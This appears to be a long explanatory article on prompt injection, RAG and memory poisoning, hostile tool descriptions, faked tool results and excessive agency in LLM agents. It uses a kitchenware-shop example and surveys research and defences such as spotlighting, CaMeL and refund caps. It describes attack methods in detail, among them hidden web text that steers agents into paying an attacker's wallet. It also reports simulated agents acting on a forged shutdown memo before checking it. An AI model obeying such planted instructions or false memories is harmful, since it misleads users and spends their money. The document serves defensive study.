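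A customer who extracts the shop's prompt learns roughly what the returns page says. But if the developer had put the order system's password in it, anyone with the prompt could try to log in directly and read other customers' addresses. The shop would have to change the password at once, and rewording the prompt would not help.

Some prompts fall between these extremes because they contain a rule the model has to enforce. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot has a daily transfer limit of $5,000 in its system prompt. Someone who reads the prompt knows which rule to attack. But the bank's real mistake was to let a language model enforce the limit. If the payment software checks every transfer, a customer who knows the limit still can't exceed it.

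A leak can also help with a later attack. Li and colleagues measure this as the difference between an attack's success rate with the extracted prompt and without it. By this measure, their own extraction method improved on earlier ones by an average of 6.0% for a chatbot and 30.5% for agents that operate phones, websites and computers. An agent's prompt often describes its tools and the steps it follows, which probably makes it more useful to an attacker than a chatbot's instructions about tone.

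For some companies, the prompt is most of the product, so a rival who extracts it can copy the service cheaply, even if the extraction endangers no customers.

### Signs in the log

If a customer talked the model out of its rules, the effect normally ends with the conversation. The assistant refuses the same request in a new session, and other customers are unaffected. The main exception is when the application has memory. If it saved a note that this customer is allowed late refunds, the problem will return for him until someone deletes the note.

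The hostile text is in the user's own messages. Staff should read the whole conversation, because someone who builds up to a request slowly may never send a message that looks hostile by itself, and a screenshot of the last exchange could leave out the messages that made the attack work. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, extraction took an average of 4.8 turns on closed commercial models and 1.3 on versions that hobbyists had fine-tuned.

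Staff should resend the log without the suspect messages, as they would for a suspect help page. They should also check that the model wrote each reply. If a reply has no matching record on the model's server, someone may have planted it through the interface.

A user's message can include text that someone else wrote. A customer might paste in a stranger's email and ask for a summary, without noticing an instruction further down. The log would show the instruction under the customer's name, even though the stranger had deceived him.

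## When the attack came in through documents, web pages or memory

The application usually fetches the hostile text itself, so the user never sees it, though sometimes a user pastes it in, as with a stranger's email, and has a chance to read it. When the application fetches it, the user asks an ordinary question and gets a bad answer because the assistant found hostile text in a comment or web page that someone else wrote. Staff won't find the attack by searching the user's messages, because it isn't there.

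### False facts and hidden instructions

The stranger's comment about 90-day refunds contained a false claim but no instruction. Suppose a second stranger posts a comment that tells the kitchenware shop's assistant to recommend a rival shop.

When the assistant promises 90 days, it is looking up an answer and reporting it faithfully, as the shop built it to do. A reporter might still call both comments prompt injection.

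Developers have put most of their effort into stopping hidden instructions. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines and colleagues at Microsoft mark retrieved text so the model can recognise it, for example by putting a special character between the words, and tell the model never to obey it. In their tests on OpenAI's models, the success rate of injections fell from over 50% to below 2%.

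This doesn't protect against the false refund period, because the model should still take facts from the marked text. A filter that searches for commands would miss it too, because it contains no command. To catch a false fact, the shop has to compare it with another source, such as the 30-day rule in the system prompt, or consider who wrote it. Keeping strangers' comments out of the index would stop both attacks.

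A planted passage can contain a false fact, an instruction, or both. To tell which, it can help to imagine a new employee who reads the passage and believes it. If she would have given the customer the same answer as the application, the passage contained a false fact. If she could have given that answer only by obeying a stranger, it contained an instruction.

### How a passage gets from a page into the context

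Retrieval usually has four steps. The software does the first two in advance, before anyone asks a question.

1. **Splitting.** The indexing program cuts each page into passages, often of a few hundred words. A cut can separate a comment from the heading "Customer comments", and the passage then looks like the shop's own text.
2. **Embedding.** A small separate model turns each passage into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
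3. **Ranking.** The software turns the customer's question into an embedding too and compares it with every passage. It keeps the *k* passages with the highest scores, and *k* is often about five.
4. **Insertion.** The software copies those passages into the context, with or without a note of where they came from.

A common score for the ranking step is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, *q* for the question and *p* for the passage:

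*similarity = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)*

The score measures closeness in meaning and takes no account of truth, so a false passage about refunds can outrank a true one.

An attacker's passage therefore has to meet two conditions. It must be among the top *k*, and it must sway the answer once it is in the context. The overall success rate is the product of the two:

*P(success) = P(retrieved) × P(sways the answer, if retrieved)*

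When the shop's staff tested the false comment, it swayed 17 of 20 answers, or 85%. If the search retrieves the comment for only half of the questions about refunds, customers will get the wrong period about 42% of the time. A report that gives only the 85% figure omits how often the search retrieves the comment.

### PoisonedRAG

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means having a model answer from retrieved text. In *PoisonedRAG* (USENIX Security 2025), Zou, Geng and colleagues designed the passages they planted to meet the two conditions.

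The researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections and chose a wrong answer for each question. Every planted passage began with the question itself, which gave the passage a high similarity score. The rest was a text of about 30 words, written by GPT-4, that supported the wrong answer. If a model that read only this text didn't give the wrong answer, the researchers had GPT-4 try again.

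The team added five such passages per question to the collection, and the software retrieved the top five. An attack counted as successful if the reply contained the wrong answer. With Google's PaLM 2 answering, the attack worked for 97% of the questions asked of a collection of 2.7 million texts, 99% for one of 5.2 million and 91% for one of 8.8 million. The researchers didn't need access to the embedding model or to PaLM 2's weights.

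Five passages in 2.7 million is about 0.0002%, but the percentage hardly matters because a planted passage competes only with the few others close to the same question. If the shop's index has three passages about refund periods, the attacker's passage has to outrank those three, however many pages the index has on other topics.

The experiment favoured the attacker in several ways. The researchers put the passages directly into the collection, so they didn't test whether an outsider could. They knew the exact wording of each question. They also planted as many passages as the software retrieved, so the model often had no correct text to compare with the false passages. However, they had to write new passages for every question they attacked.

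Retrieving more passages made the attack less successful but didn't stop it. When the software retrieved 50 passages instead of five, at most a tenth of them could be planted, yet the attack still worked about 40% of the time on one collection. Rewording the question before the search also reduced the success rate, but only somewhat.

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one planted passage per question instead of five. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) compared 13 attacks and seven defences. It found that the attacks were much less effective on expanded versions of the standard test collections, but that none of the defences gave reliable protection.

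One defence has a mathematical guarantee. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024), Xiang, Wu and colleagues have the model answer from each passage, or each small group of passages, separately, and then combine the answers. If one passage in ten is false, it can influence only one answer in ten. The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls a small part of what the software retrieves, so it wouldn't have helped when all five passages were planted, and it can't help when the only page on a subject is false.

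### The journalist who ate hot dogs

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, put a page on his website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He placed himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that doesn't exist. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI*, his article about the test, he writes that the page took him 20 minutes.

Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries above Google's search results were repeating his ranking when he asked about the subject. Anthropic's Claude wasn't fooled. The chatbots sometimes mentioned that the page might be a joke, so Germain stated on the page that it wasn't satire, and for a while they seemed to take it more seriously.

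The chatbots had searched the web, found Germain's page and summarised it. The timing rules out poisoned training data, because a company needs far longer than a day to collect new text, train a model on it and release the model. Germain's edit is further evidence against it, because changing a web page can't change the weights of a model that is already running.

The page met both conditions easily. Nobody else had ranked journalists at eating hot dogs, so a search on the subject had little else to return and nothing that contradicted the page. Researchers proposed that a similar lack of other sources explained most of the citations of the Pravda network. Germain would probably have had more trouble claiming to have won a famous contest, because many accurate pages would have named the real winner.

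Germain was one journalist testing a few chatbots, and he didn't report how often each gave the false answer. His test is still good evidence that the method can work on obscure subjects, and many commercial questions are about obscure subjects. If a customer asks a chatbot whether a little-known brand of kettle is safe, the manufacturer may have written the only page about it.

Germain didn't hack anything, despite the headline. His page contained no instructions to a model, so a prompt injection defence would have had nothing to block.

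### Hidden instructions on live websites

Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues introduced the term "indirect prompt injection" in *Not What You've Signed Up For* (2023). Until then, most discussion had been about users who typed the hostile text themselves. The researchers put instructions in their own web pages, some in code that a browser doesn't display, and had Microsoft's Bing Chat read the pages. The instructions got the chatbot to try to coax personal details out of a user who had only opened the page and asked for help.

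That was a demonstration by researchers, but by 2026 criminals were doing it too. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found on live websites. In both, the attackers first manipulated search rankings to make agents more likely to find their pages, which meets the retrieval condition. They then hid text for AI agents by moving it off the visible screen or putting it in the page's metadata, a block of structured information for machines.

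The first site imitated the documentation of a Python library. It told agents working on a programming task that they had to buy a $3 licence key to fix an error, and gave them steps to pay into the attacker's cryptocurrency wallet. The second imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, at a similar web address. Hidden text told agents to treat the site as the authoritative DeBank and to rank it first.

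Zscaler ran its own agent against the sites with 26 different models. Four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, made the payment. In the DeBank test, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the fake site as legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one, but no model was fooled when it could compare the fake with the genuine site.

Four out of 26 is a share of models, not of attempts, and it comes from tests in Zscaler's sandbox. The findings show that somebody is trying this attack on the public web and that some models would fall for it. Mascellino doesn't report how many real agents paid.

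Both sites mixed the two kinds of planted text. The programming site gave agents steps to carry out and falsely claimed that the library needed a paid key. An agent that ignores every command in a web page might still believe the claim and decide by itself that it has to pay. A second source may have worked so well in the DeBank test because it let the models check the claim, which a rule against obeying web pages wouldn't have done. An agent can also lose money only if its tools let it spend money.

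### How a passage becomes a memory

If the assistant only reads a false passage, the damage usually stops once the passage is gone, but an application with memory may keep a copy of it.

Many applications have the model review a conversation, or whatever it has just read, and write short notes for later. These notes often leave out the source. For example, "A web page claims that ABC Travel Support is the official booking provider" becomes "ABC Travel Support is the official booking provider". This happens in Forcepoint's scenario of the cancelled flight. TechRadar explains that the hidden paragraph gets through because the assistant's text extractor doesn't distinguish hidden text from visible text. When the model later reads its notes, the claim looks like something the user or the organisation had settled.

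Businesses have tried this for ordinary marketing. In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported finding more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in two months. The companies put them behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prewritten request that asked for a summary and told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted the attempts, not how many worked. The log records such a request under the user's name, even though she only clicked a button.

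An attacker may be able to plant false records in an agent's memory just by asking it ordinary questions. MINJA, an attack presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, targets agents that store records of past conversations and draw on them when answering other people. The attacker words his questions so that the agent's own answers contain a false connection, then gradually shortens the questions until the suspicious wording is gone and the false record remains. According to TechRadar, the hostile record got into memory more than 95% of the time, and the full attack worked more than 70% of the time.

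Those figures come from idealised conditions, according to a later study of agents for health records. A memory that already holds many genuine records on the same subject should be harder to poison, because the false record has to outrank them, as a planted passage does in an index. At the shop, each customer has a separate memory, so a customer who tried this would mostly affect the answers he gets himself.

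An attacker could also edit the stored notes directly. Princeton's account of attacks on an agent called Eliza treats memory injection as a separate type from direct and indirect prompt injection, and as the most dangerous of the three. The attacker quietly alters the agent's saved memory so that the agent later works from a false record of what happened. If the attacker had to break into a database to do this, the database was the first component to fail, and training the model better wouldn't prevent another break-in.

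### Recognising the attack isn't enough

A model can spot a planted rule, refuse to follow it and still leave it in place. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested this by adding rules to the files that agents read at the start of each session, meant to make them leak passwords, use tools without permission or promote a brand. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 found a rule to recommend an Amex credit card in every answer about finance. It noticed that the rule contradicted another instruction to stay neutral between brands, told the user that it looked like a prompt injection, and answered normally. But it left the user to decide whether to delete the rule, so the rule was still there for the next session.

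Across all the tests, Opus 4.7 followed the planted rules 18.3% of the time, while the rules stayed in memory 93.3% of the time. The model never followed the rule in nine of the 12 test conditions, and followed it 70% or 80% of the time in the other three. Reporting only the 18.3% would make a product look fairly safe, even though almost every planted rule was still in memory and could affect a later session or a weaker model.

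How a memory system handles sources seems to matter more than how well it remembers. *Ground Truth First* (2026) compared five designs for an agent's memory over several weeks of simulated history. Resistance to injection depended on whether a system kept material from different sources apart, and the systems that recalled facts more accurately were no better at resisting planted ones.

### Eighty agents in eight simulated worlds

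The company Emergence AI tested what happens when many agents with memories live together. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, calls the experiment Emergence World 2 and dates its release to September 2026. It had eight simulated towns with ten agents each. For about 16 days, the agents worked, voted, built tools, messaged each other and kept memories.

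According to Inc. Russia, seven of the eight towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the eighth used a mixture. The agents in the Grok 4.3 town ran out of energy on the fourth day and the town died out, so only the other seven towns went through the attack with the planted link.

That attack lasted from the fourth to the seventh day and came in three waves. In the first, an unknown sender sent the agents a message with a link to a hostile page. In the second, a similar message appeared to come from another resident of the town. In the third, the message itself contained the hostile instructions, so the agents didn't have to open a link.

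In all seven towns, agents recognised the threat and warned the others, but some kept interacting with the hostile material. In several cases, agents saved it in long-term memory as useful technical information. One agent tried to open the planted address again about 46 hours after the attack had ended. According to Techno-Science, someone who checked straight after the attack could have concluded that the problem was over.

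On the tenth day, the researchers also showed every agent a forged memo from the town's administrator. It falsely claimed that people were preparing a law to shut down advanced AI systems, including the agents' own world, but it gave no instructions. In every town, agents began to act before anyone had checked the memo. The Gemini town passed a law to preserve its heritage within 78 minutes and later abolished its central bank. Some agents in the DeepSeek town looked into the memo and published a correction after two hours and 45 minutes, but the false version kept circulating. The Claude town took two days to publish a correction.

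So agents that were fairly good at recognising a hostile link were much worse at doubting a false memo from a trusted name. This is only weak evidence of how models compare, because Emergence ran each town once. The 80 agents aren't 80 separate trials either, since agents in the same town read each other's messages and one mistake could spread to all ten. Emergence also designed the towns to expose weaknesses, and it has a commercial interest in the subject because it helps businesses build AI applications. The experiment shows that a planted address can come back after two days, but not how often that would happen in a real product.

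### Signs and repair

The clearest sign of an attack through a document or web page is malicious text in the logged context that neither the shop's staff nor the customer wrote. Staff should search the raw text the model received, because a browser won't show the hidden parts of a page. They should also save a copy straight away, because the attacker can change or remove the page, and some sites send different text to automated visitors than to people.

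The bad answer depends on the source, so it normally stops once the shop removes the source and rebuilds the index. A different model given the same search results may well give the bad answer too. A false claim about refunds affects answers about refunds, but an instruction to recommend a rival shop can affect answers on any topic, as long as the search retrieves the passage that contains it.

If earlier customers still get the wrong answer after that, the cause is probably in their memory notes. The log of the bad conversation helps less here, because it contains only the note, in the model's own words. Staff have to find the session in which the application stored the note, possibly weeks earlier, which is practical only if the application recorded where each note came from.

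Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting retrieval to approved sources, labelling each passage with its origin, checking how old documents are and keeping users' memories separate. For memory, TechRadar describes a proposal from Forcepoint to store each note with its source, whether a user has confirmed it, and a risk score. Wording meant to steer future behaviour and new suppliers or web addresses raise the score. If a new note contradicts an old one, the software holds it back until the user confirms it. This check would have caught the travel provider if the assistant already had a note about the real one. The proposal makes poisoning harder, but the model still relies fully on any note that gets through.

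Deleting the source is also not enough if other assistants have already passed the claim on. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) studies this in 36 simulated groups of people with personal assistants, where the assistants can't contact each other and material spreads only through the files their users share. Microsoft found that when information passes through a chain of unaware agents, any one agent's log may not show where it started. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes how an honest agent can republish the claim in an article that then turns up in another agent's search results. If the shop lets its assistant draft new help pages from past conversations, the 90-day period could return to the index on a page the shop itself published.

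## When the harm came through tools and permissions

A misled model can spend the kitchenware shop's money only through the software that carries out its requests. The same successful attack can therefore cost the shop nothing or thousands of pounds, depending on what the refund tool accepts.

### Too much power in the refund tool

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes a weakness that lets a model's bad output cause damage, "regardless of what is causing the LLM to malfunction". The malfunction may come from a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake by the model, so the label can apply even when nobody attacked the application. OWASP gives three root causes of the weakness, and the shop's refund tool could have all of them.

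The tool has too many functions if it can do things the assistant never needs to do. The shop only wants to refund damaged goods, but its developer may have installed a ready-made payment extension that can also change the bank account that receives the shop's payments. OWASP also warns about tools that a developer tried out, replaced and forgot to remove.

A tool has too many permissions if its login gives it more access than its task requires. For example, a refund tool with an administrator's login can refund any customer's order, even though each conversation is about one customer's orders.

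The assistant has too much autonomy if it carries out serious actions without independent confirmation. The shop may let the assistant refund £38 without confirmation, but not £4,000.

Removing one of these faults can be enough to stop an attack. In OWASP's example, a personal assistant summarises incoming email, and a hostile message makes it search the inbox for secrets and forward them. The attack would fail if the mail extension had no function for sending, if the login allowed only reading, or if the user had to press "send" herself.

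Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity backs the project, said in a statement published by OWASP (2026) that excessive agency is the risk on which expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize is sceptical of excessive agency's third place in the 2026 list. He told ReversingLabs that an AI system needs agency to find and repair its own security gaps, and that nobody can approve an agent's behaviour in advance because it is different every time. His objection is fair against rules that depend on predicting what an agent will do, but weaker against a refund limit, which applies to the amount requested however the agent arrived at it.

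### The confused deputy

Security specialists call a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf a confused deputy. The classic case, from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy, involves a compiler, a program that turns source code into software a computer can run. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells it, the compiler had permission to write statistics into a protected directory, which also contained a billing file. A user who had no right to change the billing file named it as the place to save some output, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite it.

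A customer of the shop could try something similar by asking the assistant to refund another customer's order to his own card. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who can't open the personnel database but asks an agent that has access to it for everyone's salaries. The developer can prevent this by making the tool act with the permissions of the person asking.

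Limiting a tool to the customer's permissions isn't enough when the instruction comes from a stranger. Suppose the shop adds a tool for changing delivery addresses, and a stranger posts a comment below a help page telling the assistant to send the customer's next parcel somewhere else. The customer is allowed to change her own address, so a tool with exactly her permissions will still make the change. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." To stop the attack, the software has to ask the customer to confirm the change, or check the new address against data the stranger can't edit.

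Many agents may lack such a check. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let developers choose which tools the model can call, but by default none compared the details of a call, such as the amount or the receiving account, with a fixed policy before running the tool. Developers can add that check themselves, and the paper doesn't claim to have found a bug in them.

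In his demonstration, a prepared model output contained a request to change a mock shop's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's standard code made the change. His own program, ScopeGate, blocked the same request because the account wasn't on a list the shop's operator had written in advance. This check works the same whether a hidden instruction or a backdoor in the model's weights caused the request.

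ScopeGate blocked all 48 prepared attempts to get around it, and all 29 unauthorised requests from an attacking model that was told why each request was refused. An earlier version let a request through if the amount was the special value "not a number", because the test for whether an amount is over the limit comes out false for that value. One researcher ran these tests on his own program with mock payments, so they are better evidence for the gap in the toolkits than for the strength of ScopeGate.

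He also reports that when hostile text presented an unauthorised action as part of the user's task, 12 cheaper models attempted it 60% of the time on average, compared with 19% for 15 flagship models. A shop that chooses a cheap model to handle many chats may therefore depend more on checks in its own code.

A check protects only the actions it covers. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) tested two checks outside the model, using four models and three attack routes, with 150 attempts per combination. No forbidden action ran, and at least 99.3% of legitimate ones went through. But when the attacker asked for an action the checks didn't cover, the request reached the tool in 38% of attempts with GPT-4.1-mini and 100% with GPT-4.1-nano.

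### Hostile tool descriptions

The shop's developer wrote the descriptions of its two tools, but many developers install tools that other people publish. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the tool's publisher supply its description. The model reads that description in every conversation, even if the person who installed the tool has never read it.

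In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack through a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer and include their contents in the call. Although the user had asked only for a sum, the programming assistant Cursor followed these instructions and sent the files' contents to the tool's publisher.

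A hostile tool description can also influence which tool a model chooses. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) cites 2025 work by Shi and colleagues in which poisoned tool documentation steered agents towards malicious resources. At the shop, a second tool could have a description that presents it as the required way to process refunds, and the assistant might then pass customers' details to it instead of using the real refund tool.

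The fake postmark-mcp package, which secretly copied emails to an outsider, was a different kind of attack because the hostile part was in the tool's code. The model could choose the right tool and write a correct request, and the email would still leak. Someone who reads every description before installing a tool might catch the false refund tool but would miss the altered code. A false description or hostile code can also arrive later, in an update to a tool that was harmless when the shop installed it.

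### False tool results

A model can also make a harmful request because it has false information about what has already happened. *From Recon to Free Flights* (Amit, 2026) shows how an attacker could book a flight without paying. The target is Varda, a fictional travel assistant with separate servers for flights, payments and email. Its system prompt forbids booking a flight unless a successful payment is on record.

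The attacker first makes an ordinary booking and asks Varda for the payment tool's output, which shows him the format. He then searches for a flight and finds one for $602.24. He types a fake payment result for that amount, followed by a fake reply in which Varda acknowledges the payment. When he asks for the ticket, Varda finds the fake result in the conversation and calls the booking tool with the invented transaction number.

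The flight server accepts the number because it has no way to check whether the payment exists. Its developers assumed the assistant would check. Amit recommends that the server look up every transaction number in the payments database before it issues a ticket. The attack would then fail even if the model treated the fake result as real.

This demonstration uses an invented product and reports no success rate, and Amit's employer, Akamai, sells a filter for such attacks. But the mechanism fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who wrote a passage partly by its style. Reporting that "the payment tool was hacked" would be wrong, because the payment tool never ran. The tool itself could return a false result if, for example, someone had broken into the payment server or a courier had typed a lie into the order record.

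### Output that nobody checks

Software sometimes passes a model's text straight into a database, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a web page. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026) recommends treating a model as an untrusted code generator and checking its output before anything runs. The survey cites a study that found 19 flaws that let an attacker run code on the host computer, across 11 frameworks for LLM applications.

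The shop's order-lookup tool should accept an order number and nothing else. If the tool pastes the model's text into a database command, a customer could supply an "order number" that contains another command, and the database might return every customer's address. A parameterized query prevents this, as it does with text from a web form. Pasting the model's text into a shell command can let an attacker run any program that the assistant's account can run.

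In 2025, researchers at Aim Security described EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a hostile email led the assistant to write an image link with private data in the address. The page loaded the image automatically, so the data left without the user clicking anything. The email was an indirect prompt injection, but the data could only leave because the software displayed the link without blocking it. Microsoft could therefore close this route without making the model better at recognising hostile emails.

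OWASP moved improper output handling from fifth place to tenth in 2026. Advait Patel, a security engineer, told ReversingLabs that it fell in the ranking because the entries above it had become more urgent, not because it had become safe.

### Two tests of a design

A developer can look for dangerous combinations of capabilities before an attack. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. With all three in place, an attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the model to collect the private data and send it to the attacker.

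One of Willison's examples is GitHub's official MCP server, which connects agents to the code-hosting site. Anyone could post a hostile message in a public project. An agent that read it could also open the user's private projects and publish what it found there in a proposed code change. Willison (2025) also reports on Google's programming tool Antigravity, where instructions in tiny type on a web page got the model to collect passwords and code and send them to a hostile site.

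The trifecta is a test for data theft, so it can miss other losses. Suppose the shop blocks images and links in the assistant's replies and gives it no email tool. An attacker might no longer be able to steal customers' addresses, but he could still get an undeserved refund.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes such actions. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it allows an agent no more than two of these properties in one session:

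- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It changes something or communicates externally.

Under Meta's rule, an agent that needs all three should work under human supervision or some other reliable check. The shop's assistant has all three because it reads customers' messages and strangers' comments, looks up orders and pays refunds, so it shouldn't pay a refund by itself unless the payment code can validate the request.

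But an agent with only two of the three can still do harm. For example, an assistant that reads customers' comments and publishes new help pages, but has no private data, could put the false 90-day refund period on the shop's website. Meta says the rule targets the most serious consequences of prompt injection and doesn't cover misinformation in an answer, the agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges. Meta also warns that a user may approve a bad action without reading it.

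Neither test measures how much power an agent has. A tool that can refund €30 and one that can refund €30,000 both count as able to change something. Both tests also check for hostile text from outside, so an agent could pass them even if its model contains a backdoor that an innocent message triggers.

### CaMeL and its successor

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a system meant to let an agent read untrusted text and still act safely. Building on an earlier idea of Willison's, CaMeL splits the work between two models. A privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can't call tools. A third component, which isn't a language model, runs the program, records where each piece of data came from and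 applies security rules before each tool call.

If the shop used CaMeL, the privileged model might write a program that looks up the customer's order, uses the quarantined model to check whether the courier's remark reports damage, and issues a refund if it does. If the remark also contained an instruction to refund a second order, it would have no effect, because the program has no step for that. A false report of damage could still trigger the first refund, because the program is meant to base that refund on the remark.

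The developers tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, chat and travel tasks with planted attacks. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarises the security result as eliminating nearly all the prompt injections in that test.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports a gap that appears when several agents work together. The researchers built a system in which a main agent could call a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. A user asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

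The database agent and the main agent both handled the text as untrusted data. But the main agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent wrote a program that sent the details to Julie and to the outside address.

Their successor, multi-CaMeL, makes agents send instructions and data separately. The messaging agent's privileged model would receive only an instruction to send the supplied content to Julie, and the software would insert the content later. The researchers compared the two systems on a version of AgentDojo for groups of agents, with 949 attacks on each model in each setting. The table gives the attack success rates:

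| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Most of the improvement in the average comes from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks adapted to it might succeed. They cite a large public competition in which attackers had some success against every leading model.

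The drop in task completion was clearer on a second benchmark, which had 112 tasks about industrial equipment and no attacks. Putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the losses were 13.4 points and a further 0.85. Most failures happened because the privileged model has to write its whole program before any data arrives. A CaMeL agent therefore can't add a step when a lookup shows that the task needs one, as an ordinary agent can.

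CaMeL can also be slow. *ToolFence* (2026) tested it and found it much slower than defences that only filter text or change the prompt, partly because the model has to write longer programs.

Multi-CaMeL's guarantee depends on software that correctly tracks where data came from. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that the current version can miss some indirect connections, such as a value that the program sets only if an untrusted remark contains "yes". They also tested it without extra security rules on the data, so the results cover attacks that add new actions, but not those that change the details of a planned one.

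### What a refund cap is worth

The shop may not be able to accept a defence that fails at a fifth of its ordinary tasks. A limit in the payment code is much simpler, and its value is easy to calculate.

Suppose the shop's assistant handles 10,000 chats a day. In 50 of them, someone tries to get an undeserved refund, and 2% of those attempts succeed, so the shop pays one undeserved refund a day. Then someone publishes a trick that works 80% of the time, and the same 50 attempts produce 40 refunds.

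*daily loss = hostile chats × success rate × amount per refund*

If each successful attacker gets €400, the daily loss rises from €400 to €16,000. Now suppose the payment code caps automatic refunds at €30 and sends larger ones to a member of staff, who rejects the undeserved ones:

| | Successful attempts per day | Loss at €400 each | Loss with a €30 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the trick is public | 1 | €400 | €30 |
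| After the trick is public | 40 | €16,000 | €1,200 |

The cap doesn't make the model harder to trick, so the success rate still rises from 2% to 80% and the loss still grows fortyfold. But no wording can get more than €30 out of a single request, because the code only compares two numbers and doesn't use the conversation.

A cap on each refund isn't enough. An attacker could ask for €30 fourteen times and get more than €400, unless the code also adds up the refunds for each order and customer. If the trick became public, it would probably attract more attackers. With 500 hostile chats a day instead of 50, the capped loss would be €12,000, so the shop also needs a daily total at which automatic refunds stop.

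The cap would also delay some honest customers. The cracked kettle cost £38, which is over the cap, so its owner would have to wait for a member of staff. The shop can choose a higher cap if the time saved is worth more than the extra losses.

### What the tool logs show

When a misled model misuses a tool, the tool's own log can look normal. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the user allowed the first agent only to read. The payment service receives a valid login and pays. It can verify which program made the call, but it can't detect that a stranger's email caused it.

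The main sign is therefore a call that the permissions allowed but nobody with authority wanted. The shop's staff can ask the customer whether she wanted the refund and check whether the shop's rules allowed it. They should then trace each detail of the call, such as the amount or the receiving account, through the logged context, as they would trace the 90-day period.

If the context contains a payment approval that the payment provider has no record of, someone faked a tool result. If strange calls began in unrelated conversations just after the shop installed or updated a tool, staff should check that tool's description for malicious instructions. If a normal-looking lookup request appears alongside a database command that the developer never wrote, the application probably failed to check the model's output.

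If the payment provider has a record of a refund but the assistant's log contains no request for it, the model may not have been involved. Someone could have stolen the tool's login and used it directly, in which case the shop would need to replace the login at once. If the log does contain the request but staff find no hostile text that could have prompted it, the model may have made a mistake, and the refund tool needs the same limits.

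## When a guardrail failed: which one, and at what level

Someone who "bypassed the guardrails" may have got past a refund cap, a model's trained refusal or something else. Specialists' terms can be just as broad. In *Explained*, Kumari cites Microsoft's definition of a jailbreak as a technique that makes an AI system's safeguards fail, with consequences that depend on what the safeguards were for. Kumari also reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, has released a first framework for rating how serious a jailbreak is, covering attempts to get past cybersecurity safeguards.

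Guardrails can work at at least seven levels, and the kitchenware shop could use all of them. The table lists them from the model outwards to the computer that runs the software.

| Level | What it works on | What it can't take into account | Who runs it | Learned or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | The whole context | Who really wrote each passage | The model's developer, and anyone who fine-tunes the model | Learned |
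| System prompt rules | The whole context | Facts that aren't in the context | The shop's developer writes them, and the model applies them | Fixed wording, learned application |
| Input filter | The text the software sends to it, often only the user's message | The reply, and any text that enters by another route | The shop, the filter's supplier or the model's host | Usually learned |
| Output filter | The reply, sometimes together with the question | Actions the tools have already taken | The same as for the input filter | Either |
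| Checks on tool calls | The tool's name and details such as the amount | Whether the reason for the request is true | The shop's developer or the payment provider | Usually fixed |
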